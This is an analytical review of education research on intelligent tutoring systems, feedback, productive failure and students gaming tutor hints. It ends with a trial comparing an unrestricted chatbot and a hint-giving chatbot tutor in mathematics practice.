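Kulik and Fletcher's meta-analysis of 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems found a median effect of 0.66 compared with conventional teaching, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. Other reviewers had found smaller effects. Ma and others averaged 107 findings and got 0.43. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found about 0.35 for college students but only about 0.05 for school mathematics. Slavin and others found 0.12 in seven evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used system, and considered it trivial.

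Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the comparison group. In the college studies, students with an intelligent tutor did 0.86 standard deviations better than students who received no instruction and 0.37 better than students in conventional classes. They did 0.25 worse than students with human tutors, which is hard to reconcile with VanLehn's finding that intelligent and human tutors are equally effective.

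Kulik and Fletcher found much larger gains on tests that the evaluators had developed locally than on standardized ones. Local tests are likely to resemble the tutor's problems, so they require less transfer. Kulik and Fletcher also excluded from the main analysis any evaluation that software failures or poor administration had seriously disrupted. They examined four evaluations with flawed implementations separately and found small effects. The figure of 0.66 therefore describes tutors that worked as intended, and a school that buys one may see smaller gains. All of these reviews predate tutors built on large language models, which can discuss a student's reasoning far more freely than the programs in VanLehn's substep category.

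### Feedback that lowers performance

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 review covered 131 studies of feedback, many of them outside schools, with more than 12,000 participants. The average effect was about 0.4, but around a third of individual effects were negative.

A third of the results were negative, so some of the feedback probably did harm. Chance would produce some negative results even if feedback always helped, but probably not that many. If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations in every study and each study compared two groups of 20 people, about one result in ten would be negative.

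Kluger and DeNisi attributed the harm to where feedback directs a person's attention. They described a hierarchy with the details of carrying out a task at the bottom, the task as a whole in the middle and the self at the top. Feedback that points to a faulty step keeps attention on the details, where the person can act on the feedback. A student who hears that she ranks near the bottom of the class may start thinking about her ability, her reputation or whether to give up, which leaves less attention for the algebra. Praise can have a similar effect because it is also about the person.

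The results fit this account. Feedback had weaker effects when it threatened self-esteem or consisted of praise, and stronger effects when it included the correct solution. But Kluger and DeNisi mostly inferred from the content of the messages where people's attention went, and other differences between the studies could produce the same pattern. The account also applies only to people. An algorithm that adjusts a model's weights from a score has no concern for its reputation, so if detailed feedback helps models more than bare scores do, there must be another reason.

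### The information in feedback

In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 educational studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. Both averages are well below the 0.79 that Hattie had earlier obtained by averaging whole meta-analyses, a method that can count the same study several times.

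Some of the extreme values were not credible. An earlier meta-analysis, on music as a reward, listed an effect of 11.98 for one study's mathematics test, which would put the average rewarded student about twelve standard deviations above the others. The original study did not report standard deviations, and Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out where the number came from.

They then divided feedback into three types according to how much information it carries.

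| Type of feedback | Content | Effects | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with little information about the task | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | Whether the answer was right, the correct answer, or how to perform the task better | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | Corrective information plus help with monitoring one's own attention, emotions or motivation | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

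Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback is more effective the more information it contains. The difference between the first and last rows is too large to be sampling error, but the categories don't match the levels of help an overseer chooses between. "Corrective" covers everything from a statement that the answer was wrong to the full correction, so the table doesn't show which of those works better. To count as high-information, feedback also had to help students regulate their own learning. If a tutor wrote a page on every error in a proof, that feedback could still count as corrective.

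As with VanLehn's table, no one randomly assigned students across these categories, so studies of rich feedback may also have involved better teachers, longer courses or tests closer to the lessons. Wisniewski and colleagues could classify only 319 effects by type, about a third of the total, and they relied on the studies' abstracts to do it. Even within the high-information category, they estimate that about three quarters of the variation among results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The category's average of 0.99 is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of any one kind of detailed feedback.

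The average effect also varied with study design. It was 0.42 in studies with a control group and 0.63 in those that only tested the same students before and after feedback. Without a control group, researchers may credit feedback with progress the students would have made anyway, so 0.42 is the better estimate. It is also close to Kluger and DeNisi's figure.

Researchers and journals may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Effects in journal articles averaged 0.49, against 0.36 in dissertations, which students have to write up whatever they find. Wisniewski and colleagues checked further with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against the size of the study. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average. They did so among the dissertations but not among the journal articles, as one would expect if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

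Feedback had a smaller average effect on motivation (0.33) than on knowledge and skill. About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86 per cent of the interventions that produced them were rewards or punishments that carried little information. This agrees with Kluger and DeNisi that feedback can backfire when it judges people without telling them what to do differently.

### Feedback on fewer attempts

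An overseer can also vary how often to give feedback. Most of the theory on this comes from research on physical skills, in which a person might repeatedly try to move a lever a set distance and hear after each attempt how far off it was. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis, which Schooler and Anderson tested on programming students, in a 1984 paper to explain how such feedback could have opposite effects during practice and afterwards. Feedback after every attempt guides the learner towards the right movement, so practice goes well. But the learner may rely on it and pay too little attention to how the movement feels, and then has no way to judge the movement when the feedback stops.

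To test this, researchers usually give one group feedback on every attempt and another on only some of them, then test both without feedback. The important test comes about a day later, because results straight after practice may reflect temporary effects such as fatigue. In a well-known 1990 paper, Winstein and Schmidt reported that learners did better on a delayed test when they had received feedback on about half their attempts, tapering off over practice, than when they had received it every time. Textbooks adopted the principle that less frequent feedback can improve learning.

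"Less frequent" feedback can mean fewer messages or feedback on a smaller share of attempts. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), in an earlier meta-analysis of these experiments, call the first measure absolute frequency and the second relative frequency. A learner who gets feedback on 50 of 100 attempts has half the absolute and half the relative frequency of one who gets it on all 100. If the first learner instead makes 200 attempts and gets feedback on half of them, both learners get 100 messages, but the first has practised twice as much. No design can change the share of attempts that get feedback while holding both attempts and messages equal, so any benefit of reduced feedback can have more than one explanation.

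The hypothesis predicts that people who get frequent feedback will do better during practice but worse on the delayed test than people who get less. *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning*, which McKay and others published in 2022, set out to test for this reversal and for publication bias, starting from 1,662 articles. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* reports that the effect of reducing feedback did not differ significantly between the immediate and delayed tests. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

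Experiments on physical skills are often very small, so they can miss a real reversal. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) reanalysed research on two other ways of improving practice, letting learners control part of it and raising their expectations of success. They estimated that the average study had a statistical power of 6 per cent, so it would detect a real effect of the estimated size only about six times in a hundred. At the usual threshold for significance, a study of something with no effect gives a positive result five times in a hundred. Such a literature can consist largely of lucky results, and McKay and colleagues concluded that selective reporting had greatly exaggerated the benefits.

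One of those practices, learner control, is directly relevant to giving help. In the first experiments on it, people decided when to receive feedback. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, 2022) reports that the benefit of this control is small and not currently distinguishable from zero. Razzaq and Heffernan's students learned more from hints they requested than from hints they didn't, but the research on physical skills gives little reason to expect that result to hold generally.

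An overseer therefore has only a weak reason to withhold feedback on some attempts if the reason is that people recommend it for motor skills. A more specific explanation for Schooler and Anderson's programming results is that the group given delayed feedback had a chance to find its own errors first. Skipping feedback on every second attempt would not necessarily give learners that chance.

### Trying before being taught

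In productive failure, a method developed by the education researcher Manu Kapur, the teacher withholds help at the start and then gives a great deal of it. Students first tackle a problem they haven't been taught to solve. They might invent ways to measure how consistently a footballer scores before they have heard of the standard deviation. Most don't find the standard method, so the teacher then compares it with their attempts and explains why it works better. Supporters argue that the attempt brings out what students already know and shows them what they are missing, so they understand the explanation more deeply.

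Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which one group solved problems before instruction and the other received instruction first. On tests of conceptual understanding and transfer, the problem-first groups scored 0.36 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). On tests of procedures, such as carrying out a calculation, the difference was −0.03, which is effectively zero.

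The benefit was larger when the teaching built on the students' own solutions. This suggests that failure alone helps little and that much of its value depends on the explanation that follows. Studies of general skills, such as designing a fair experiment, slightly favoured giving instruction first. Sinha and Kapur suggest that students working on such skills may not be able to tell which of their actions failed, and so may not know what to learn from the lesson.

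About half the comparisons were quasi-experiments, in which researchers assigned whole classes to a method and the classes could differ in more than the order of teaching, such as in who taught them or whether students worked in groups. These studies also followed Kapur's design much more closely, meeting on average 77 per cent of his criteria against 32 per cent in the randomized experiments. The most faithful versions of productive failure have therefore mostly been tested less rigorously. Sinha and Kapur reply that a strict experiment, which must keep everything but the order the same, may compare two poor lessons.

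They also report that the true effect may be as large as 0.87 after allowing for publication bias, but there are good reasons to prefer the original 0.36. Such a correction normally lowers an average. The method they used, a p-curve, considers only statistically significant results. When effects vary from study to study, these come disproportionately from studies with large effects, so the method overestimates the average across all studies. Another check found no sign that small, unfavourable studies were missing.

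Critics of the method, such as Kirschner and others (2006), use the same argument about working memory that researchers use to explain why worked examples help beginners. Ashman and others (2020) reported that the advantage of solving problems first may shrink as the material becomes more complex. The youngest students in the meta-analysis, in grades 2 to 5, did slightly better with instruction first. Sinha and Kapur give the difference as −0.09, but their confidence interval of −0.92 to −0.16 does not contain that value, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Sinha and Kapur suggest that young children may know too little about the topic, or about how to check their own work, to benefit from an unaided attempt, and they recommend giving them more help during the first phase.

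## What tutoring logs show about students who exploit help

The trials and reviews compare the help that tutors offer, but students don't always use it as the designers intended. A student may read a hint to understand a step or click past it to reach the answer. To see the difference, researchers observe lessons or analyse a tutor's log, which records each answer and hint request with its time. These studies follow students through ordinary schoolwork and don't randomly assign them to misuse help, so those who misuse it may differ from their classmates in other ways.

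### Gaming in the classroom

Students were exploiting teaching software decades before researchers agreed on a name for it. Baker traces the first report, in *Gaming the System*, to 1973, when students took computer lessons on teletype machines. One high-school student called the behavior "sleazing", which was too pejorative for most publications, so Baker held a contest to find a better term.

Students "game the system" when they get correct answers and advance through the lessons by exploiting regularities in the tutor's help and feedback, without thinking about the material. Some click through hints until they reach the answer, which researchers call help abuse or hint abuse. Others guess systematically, entering 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, or ticking every box in a multiple-choice question, until the tutor accepts something. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in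 Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, add less obvious forms, such as choosing to work on material the student has already memorised.

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) compared gaming with other ways of not working among 70 students aged 12 to 14, who spent two class periods learning to draw scatterplots with a mathematics tutor. An observer watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, from the corner of the eye, and recorded the first behaviour. The observers fixed the order of students before class so that conspicuous behaviour would not attract extra attention. They counted a student as gaming only if the student made several rapid wrong answers or hint requests within the 20 seconds.

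They made 563 observations, about eight per student. Students were working on the material 82 per cent of the time, and the table shows what they did for the rest.

| Behaviour | Share of time | Students who did it at least once | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Doing nothing | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
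| Doing something else alone | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so gaming accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in test scores. Gaming was the only one of the four behaviours with a statistically significant correlation, and it predicted the final score about as well as the pretest did (0.32). If these behaviours reduced learning only by using up time, chatting should have mattered more than gaming, because students chatted nearly four times as much as they gamed.

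The observers rarely saw gaming, though. It made up three per cent of the 563 observations, or about 17, and they saw 17 different students gaming, so they must have caught most of them only once. Baker and colleagues classed eight of these students as frequent gamers because gaming made up more than a tenth of the observations of each. A student observed eight times would pass that threshold with a single instance.

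### Harmful and non-harmful gaming

Software can examine far more behaviour than an observer can. Baker, Roll and colleagues (2005), in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, used a gaming detector, a program they had trained on logs and classroom observations to judge every student action. It uses 26 features of each action, including how long it took, the student's earlier errors on the same skill and the tutor's estimate of whether the student already knew that skill.

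While developing the detector, the researchers found that students who gamed the tutor fell into two groups, those who learned the material anyway and those who didn't. Human observers couldn't tell the groups apart, but the detector could. The students who didn't learn tended to game on the hardest steps. This makes sense, since a student who can already label an axis loses little by clicking through the hints for that step, while one who can't misses the practice she most needs.

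In the 2005 study of 102 students, harmful gaming was associated with lower final scores even after the researchers controlled for pretest scores, but non-harmful gaming was not. Baker and colleagues report a correlation of −0.33 for harmful gaming, but their F statistic corresponds to about −0.23. The result is also partly circular, because the researchers separated harmful from non-harmful gaming by whether students learned, and they trained their detector partly on data from this same study. The association therefore doesn't establish that gaming held students back.

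A detector may also fail outside its training setting. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues point out that a new group of students may develop its own tricks. Screens also differ between lessons, so the same behaviour can look quite different in the logs. Tutors and log formats also change over the years, which led Levin, Baker and colleagues to ask, in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, whether to trust a detector a decade after its developers built it.

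### Too many hints and too few

Aleven and colleagues wrote 57 rules describing productive and unproductive ways of seeking help, rather than training a detector on examples, and applied them to existing logs. The rules classified 72 per cent of students' actions as unproductive. Students often used hints to find answers without trying to understand them. They also frequently avoided help that would probably have benefited them, and often acted too quickly to have thought much. The quality of students' help-seeking accounted for as much of the variation in their learning gains as their errors did.

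The 72 per cent figure depends on the researchers' idea of how a good student behaves. If nearly three quarters of students' actions break the rules, some of the rules may be too strict, and Aleven and colleagues concluded that theirs needed adjusting.

Estimates of hint abuse also depend on how researchers count actions. LearnLab's *Help abuse* reports that in one unit of a geometry tutor, students abused hints on 36 per cent of their actions, but only 14 per cent if a run of rapid requests counts as a single action. If a student clicks quickly through four hints and then enters the answer, four of five actions are abuse by the first method and one of two by the second. Rapid clicks take little time, so a high share of actions is compatible with the 3 per cent of classroom time that observers recorded in the scatterplot lessons.

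Many students ask for help too rarely. Ido Roll, who worked on several of these studies, told Education Week (2011) that students in grades 10 and 11 using mathematics tutors pressed the help button after 25 per cent of their errors and tried again after the other 75 per cent. Even after five or six failed attempts, they were still more likely to try again than to ask for help. Making hints harder to get to stop some students abusing them may therefore discourage others who already ask too rarely.

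But some of what researchers call help avoidance may be a sensible way to learn. Roll and colleagues reported in 2014 that, on steps students knew poorly, trying first was associated with better learning than asking for help. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to ask for a hint when you don't know what to do. A beginner may not know enough to follow the hint, or a failed attempt may make the hint easier to understand, much as supporters of productive failure argue. Or the students who tried first may have been more determined to learn.

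### Bottom-out hints as worked examples

A bottom-out hint can serve as a worked example, and if the early hints are too abstract, skipping them may be the quickest way for a student to get one. The usual definitions of gaming still count this as avoiding the work.

Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, tested this idea on logs from Aleven and Koedinger's geometry trial, in which one group named the theorem behind each step and another used the standard tutor. They estimated how long a student spent thinking about the last hint, without trying to work out why the student had asked for it. They assumed that a student who is learning from a hint will take some time over it.

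The log does not record thinking time directly. A student may think about the hint before entering the answer, or enter it first and then consider why it was right. In the second case, the log counts the thinking as part of the time spent on the next step. Shih and colleagues therefore added two estimates:

hint time = (T₁ − E) + (T₂ − B)

T₁ is the student's median time between seeing a bottom-out hint and entering the correct answer, and E is the time it takes just to enter an answer, about one second. T₂ is the student's median time to make the next move, and B is the median time for the same move when the student completed the previous step without a bottom-out hint.

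Suppose a student typically enters the answer 7 seconds after the hint and makes the next move 9 seconds later, compared with 6 seconds after a step that needed no such hint. The student's estimated thinking time is (7 − 1) + (9 − 6) = 9 seconds. The researchers used medians because a student may be chatting or looking out of the window, and one entry in the log lasted more than 25 minutes.

Among 18 students who used the standard tutor, hint time had a correlation of 0.48 with learning gain. Total time on the tutor had a correlation of only 0.23, so the result did not simply reflect longer work. Among 19 students who had to name theorems, Shih and colleagues measured the second part of the thinking more directly, using the time students spent naming the theorem after a bottom-out hint. That time had a correlation of 0.41 with learning gain.

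The groups are small. With 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.77. More careful students may also read hints for longer and learn more for other reasons. Shih and colleagues found almost no correlation between hint time and pretest scores, but this is weak evidence that stronger students weren't producing the result, because many pretest scores were near the bottom of the scale and so didn't measure well who was stronger.

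Students whose hint time was higher over the whole course than early in it tended to learn more, but this result comes from only 15 students and did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

Even so, the study gives a good reason not to treat every request for the last hint as abuse. LearnLab's entry describes students clicking through the early hints too fast to read them, then typically studying the last one for some time before entering the answer. If they use that time to work out why the answer is right, they may learn as much as from a worked example.

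### Differences between students and between lessons

Researchers first thought students might game because they cared more about performing well than about learning, or because they were anxious and didn't believe they could succeed otherwise. Baker and colleagues tested both ideas in 2005 by giving students a questionnaire with the pretest. Neither performance goals nor anxiety correlated significantly with gaming. Students with performance goals worked more slowly and made fewer errors, perhaps because they wanted to get each step right.

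Students who gamed in the harmful way liked computers and the tutor less, but the correlations were only about −0.2, so each attitude accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers suggest that these students may not believe a computer's hints can help them, or may be refusing to work in a way the teacher won't notice. The questionnaire can't show which explanation is right, and it tested motivation crudely, with only two items on goals.

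Baker, Corbett and colleagues later found, in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, that differences between lessons in a middle-school mathematics tutor accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in gaming, compared with 16 per cent for differences between students.

In an algebra tutor, the lesson and the student each accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in how much students exploited the software. Baker and colleagues still judged the lesson to be the better predictor, because their model used 21 parameters for the lessons and 58 for the students. A model with more parameters can fit chance variation more closely, so an equally good fit with fewer parameters is better evidence of a real pattern.

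A team of designers, researchers and a teacher listed 79 ways algebra lessons could differ. Baker and colleagues applied a gaming detector to about 1.2 million student actions and looked for lesson features associated with gaming. Many of these features made lessons confusing or abstract: unclear toolbar icons, problems that used the same number for two different quantities, and hints that referred to abstract principles. Students gamed less in lessons whose problems included some text that was not strictly mathematical. A model combining a cluster of eight such features with two others explained 56 per cent of the variation in gaming between lessons.

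Lessons also had somewhat more gaming when their final hints more often spelled out what to do, as one would expect if students click through hints to reach the answer. But this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the feature did not significantly improve a model that already included the confusing features. Students may game more because a lesson is unclear than because the answer is easy to get.

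LearnLab's *Closing the Loop* reports that the lesson model predicted gaming almost six times as well as any earlier model based on differences between students. This comparison favours the lesson model because an average across many students is steadier than one student's behaviour, and so easier to predict. The analysis also covered only about 20 lessons. With 79 features to test, chance alone would produce about four significant results at the usual threshold, and the researchers chose the features in their final model after seeing which ones worked.

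In 2011, Muldner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that which student was working predicted gaming better than which problem they were working on. They analysed logs from six college physics classes that used the Andes tutor for homework and test preparation. The result surprised them, so they checked it on logs from high-school students using an algebra tutor and found the same thing.

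The two groups made slightly different comparisons, since a lesson contains many problems. They also used different detectors, and one that counts more kinds of rapid clicking as gaming may single out different students. College students doing homework can choose when to work and when to stop, so their habits may have more influence than in a supervised lesson. These differences don't fully explain the conflict, because the second analysis by Muldner and colleagues used high-school data. But in Baker's algebra figures, lesson and student were equally predictive, which conflicts less with Muldner and colleagues' result than the headline conclusions suggest.

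Baker later accepted a former colleague's view that gaming has many causes. The setting also matters. Another colleague told him that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In the classrooms he observed, students typically stopped when a teacher told them to, but started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

### Gaming as a cause or a symptom

Students who know little may both game more and learn less, even if gaming does no harm. In the 2004 study, the eight frequent gamers averaged 44 per cent on the final test, compared with 78 per cent for students whom the observers never saw gaming. But the frequent gamers had averaged 8 per cent on the pretest, compared with 49 per cent for the others.

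Baker and colleagues therefore looked at 24 students who had also scored 17 per cent or less on the pretest but whom the observers never saw gaming. Their average score rose 61 points, from 7 per cent to 68, while the frequent gamers' average rose 36. With only eight frequent gamers, the difference in final scores had a p-value of 0.10. The evidence from the whole sample was stronger. The correlation between gaming and final scores weakened only slightly, from −0.38 to −0.34, after the researchers adjusted for pretest scores and general academic achievement.

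This makes it unlikely that low prior knowledge explains the whole difference. But the pretest can't separate students very well when they all score close to zero. One may be nearly ready to understand scatterplots while another doesn't know what an axis is. Adjusting for test scores also doesn't account for motivation, and a student who doesn't care enough to read hints may not try very hard on the final test either.

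The size of the gap is also puzzling, because a student who games for a tenth of the time still has the rest for learning, so lost time alone could hardly explain a gap of 25 points. Students may game on exactly the steps they most need to practise, and the detector's results on harmful gaming support this. Or gaming may reflect a way of approaching the tutor that limits learning even when the student isn't gaming. General boredom is a less likely explanation, because the frequent gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour as students who never gamed (15 per cent against 14).

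Baker and colleagues acknowledge that gaming may be only a symptom of how a student approaches the tutor. If so, software that stops it might have no effect on learning. To find out, researchers would have to change how much students game and then measure what they learn.

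## Trials of ways to prevent misuse of help

In a trial published in 2006, Baker and colleagues made such a change by adding an animated dog called Scooter the Tutor to the scatterplot lesson. According to Koedinger and colleagues, Scooter looked happy while students worked normally and increasingly displeased when the gaming detector picked up harmful gaming. If a student reached the answer by gaming, Scooter set extra exercises on the idea the student had skipped.

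The trial took place in five classes at two schools near Pittsburgh, with 51 students in each group. Observers saw 18 per cent of students gaming in the group with Scooter and 33 per cent in the group without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Students who gamed did so about as often in both groups, and there was no sign that a student gamed less after an angry look or a set of exercises from Scooter. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that Scooter's mere presence may have put some students off gaming.

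The two groups learned about the same amount overall. But the third of students who got the most exercises from Scooter started behind their classmates and caught up. In the group without Scooter, students who often gamed in the harmful way also started behind, but fell further behind. Scooter's angry expressions had no association with learning, so any benefit from Scooter probably came from the extra practice. The overall result is weak evidence either way. Scooter's group had about eight fewer students who gamed, and only 73 of the 102 students took both tests, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit from reduced gaming.

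### Scooter in the Philippines

Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics*, repeated the experiment with 126 students at a large high school in Quezon City. Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues (2010) had found in *Comparing Disengaged Behavior within a Cognitive Tutor in the USA and Philippines* that students in the Philippines gamed this lesson more than American students did. The researchers thought Scooter might work even better there, because Philippine culture puts more weight on social norms and respect for authority.

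Students gamed more with Scooter (18.8 per cent of the time) than without him (12.0 per cent). Many told the researchers they had gamed to get the exercises, which they saw as help with the subject rather than a penalty. They also liked Scooter, whereas the American students who received the most interventions had liked him less than their classmates did.

The increase in gaming was probably modest. Rodrigo and colleagues report an effect size of 1.86, but their t statistic of 1.99 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.36. They also measured gaming with the same detector that triggered Scooter's reactions. The American team had avoided doing this for fear of bias.

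Scores rose from 17 to 61 per cent across the two groups, with no significant difference between the groups, and students who received more exercises did not learn more. The study did not reproduce the American pattern, although its abstract still describes Scooter as improving learning. In *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, Rodrigo and Beck (2016) studied students who keep practising a skill without mastering it, and found no effect of Scooter on this problem either.

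Observers judged the students in Quezon City to be confused about half the time, with or without Scooter. It was reasonable for confused students to want more exercises, but they could get them only by gaming. A button that offered extra practice would have served them better than exercises given as a penalty.

### Teaching students to ask for help

The Help Tutor was a more direct attempt to change how students use hints. *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) describes two studies, with 58 and 67 students, that added it to a geometry tutor. The Help Tutor compared each student's actions with rules for good help-seeking, developed from those Aleven had applied to earlier logs. A student who kept guessing at an unfamiliar step might get a message suggesting a hint, and one who rushed might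 get advice to slow down. In the second study, students also had a short lesson on help-seeking and practised judging what they already knew.

Their project report, *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, says that 17 per cent of students' actions in the first study broke the rules, and that the more often students broke them, the less they tended to learn (a correlation of −0.42). With the Help Tutor, students made fewer of these errors, asked for fewer bottom-out hints and spent longer reading hints. Some of this improvement lasted after the messages stopped. In the month after the second study, students who had received the messages read a hint for 12 seconds before asking for the next, compared with 8 seconds for the others.

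But students did not learn more geometry with the Help Tutor. In both studies, test scores were almost the same with and without it, and Roll and colleagues point out that there was not even a trend toward a difference.

Students may have followed the messages without changing how they decided when to ask. Koedinger and colleagues report that the groups did not differ in their first action on a new step, before any message could appear. The Help Tutor group also did not make better use of optional hints on a paper test. In the second study, the Help Tutor group gave better answers to questions about what a student should do in various situations, so they seem to have known the advice but not wanted to apply it. In interviews, students often agreed with the messages but disliked getting them.

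The tutor's scoring also gave students a reason to ignore the advice. It estimated each student's knowledge from their first action on a step, so a lucky guess earned full credit and a wrong guess was penalized no more than a hint request. Telling students to ask for help sooner does little to change that incentive.

Shih and colleagues found that students who thought for longer about bottom-out hints learned more. The Help Tutor raised reading time by half without improving students' geometry. The comparison is imperfect because Shih and colleagues measured time on the last hint only. Still, time spent on a hint may mostly be a sign that a student is trying to understand it. A student who has been told to slow down can look at the screen for four more seconds without working anything out. Roll and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and also suggest that poor help-seeking may be a symptom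 of low motivation.

Koedinger and colleagues contrast the Help Tutor with two tutors that did improve learning, one that made students name the theorem behind each step and one that let them see and correct their own spreadsheet errors. Students had to do these things to finish the task, but they could dismiss the Help Tutor's comments on their study habits. Each successful tutor also dealt with only one habit. These differences may explain the results, but this is only a hypothesis, as Koedinger and colleagues say, because the systems are few and differ in many ways.

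Other attempts to discourage gaming have also affected behaviour and learning differently. Walonoski and Heffernan showed students and teachers graphs of students' gaming. Students gamed less, even in later units without the graphs, but the researchers did not measure learning. Arroyo and others gave advice between problems to students who gamed. These students switched to other forms of gaming, yet they learned more and came to like the tutor better. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that advice between problems may be less disruptive than Scooter, which interrupted students as soon as they finished a step.

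Few of these features reached ordinary classrooms. Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, observes that developers often left even apparently successful ones out of the widely used versions of the same tutors. He had hoped that tutors would respond to gaming as it happened, but he now considers keeping the software simple and having people use the data to improve it. Gaming varied strongly between lessons in Baker's earlier work, so rewriting a confusing lesson might well do more to reduce it than adding an animated dog to the tutor.

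### Delaying hints and feedback

A tutor can also remove the opportunity to game the system. Murray and VanLehn tried a mild version in 2005, making students wait ten seconds for a hint and advising them to ask only when they needed one. Students used fewer hints but did no better overall. The students who knew least may have benefited, but the study was too small to be sure.

In *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers*, Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger restriction in a randomized trial with 779 students. All the students worked on the same 218 algebra problems in ASSISTments over nine half-hour sessions. One group could request up to three hints per problem, the last a bottom-out hint, and could keep submitting answers until one was right. The other group submitted one answer per problem and got feedback and hints only after finishing the problem set, so they had almost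 no opportunity to game.

The researchers wanted to know whether the delay was better for students who tend to game, but they could detect gaming only in the group with immediate help. They modelled how gaming in that group related to information collected before the trial, such as test scores and attitudes to mathematics. They then used the model to estimate how much each student in the delayed group would have gamed with immediate help, and compared students with similar tendencies in the two groups.

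| Students' estimated tendency to game | Effect of immediate rather than delayed help, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.18 |
| Second quarter | 0.09 |
| Third quarter | 0.03 |
| Highest quarter | −0.02 |

The effect for students prone to gaming was −0.02, which is too small to matter. Vanacore and colleagues conclude that these students may benefit from delayed help, but it would be more accurate to say that they gained nothing from immediate help. The decline down the table is also uncertain, as the model's estimated probability that the benefit of immediate help falls as the tendency to game rises is 93 per cent.

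The trial also offers some evidence on whether gaming causes poor learning or is a symptom of it. Each one-unit rise in the estimated tendency to game was associated with final scores about 0.48 standard deviations lower in the group with immediate help and 0.37 lower in the delayed group. Students prone to gaming therefore did badly even when they had no hints to exploit, which suggests that most of their disadvantage has another source. However, the estimates are imprecise, and students without hints could still avoid the work by submitting careless answers.

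Delaying help for everyone would probably harm the majority who use it properly. Vanacore and colleagues propose disabling immediate hints and feedback only for students whom a detector identifies as gaming the system. They did not test this, and they warn that it could frustrate students.

The same trial assigned other students to two algebra games. In DragonBox, players learn the rules of algebra by isolating a box that contains a dragon. Students assigned to it scored slightly higher than students with immediate hints (about 0.08 standard deviations), however prone they were to gaming. In From Here to There!, players turn one expression into another in as few steps as possible. Students assigned to it did no better on average than students with immediate hints, and those most prone to gaming probably did worse. The game's more abstract goals may be one reason, since students in the tutor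 logs also gamed more in confusing and abstract lessons.

Richey and colleagues had a more encouraging result in 2021, when they compared a learning game with an equivalent tutor that had no game features. Students who played the game exploited the software less and learned more, and the lower rate of exploitation statistically accounted for the whole improvement in learning. This is among the better evidence that students learn more when they exploit the software less. But the researchers randomly assigned the game, not the amount of exploitation, so the game could have caused both results in some other way, such as by making students more interested.

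### Predicting when a student needs help

These measures deal mainly with students who take too much help. Maniktala and colleagues (2020) also wanted to reach those who avoid it. They worked with a tutor for logic proofs, where a student can make a series of valid steps that lead nowhere. Using earlier students' solutions, they built a program to predict whether a student's next step would be unproductive. If so, the tutor showed a hint at the start of the step without waiting for a request.

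Students who received these hints avoided help less than a control group and were more likely to get help when they needed it. The researchers used their own predictor to judge when students needed help, so this part of the result is somewhat circular. On the final test, which is better evidence, the students who had received the hints wrote shorter proofs in less time.

Students in Razzaq and Heffernan's study learned less from unrequested hints than from hints they asked for, but the unrequested hints appeared after every wrong answer, including slips the students could have corrected alone. The two results are compatible if unrequested help is useful only when the tutor can detect that a student is stuck.

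### Chatbots in mathematics lessons

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tutoring systems as largely interactive problem sets with hints and feedback. A student with a chatbot can ask for the answer to almost any problem instead of clicking through hints to reach it.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same language model with instructions to give hints rather than full answers. The control group had only their usual books and notes. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without any of these aids.

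| Chatbot | Practice score compared with control | Unaided exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who used GPT Base, many of them just to get answers, became dependent on it and later did worse on their own than students who had never had a chatbot. GPT Tutor avoided this harm and more than doubled practice scores, but it didn't make students better at solving problems alone.

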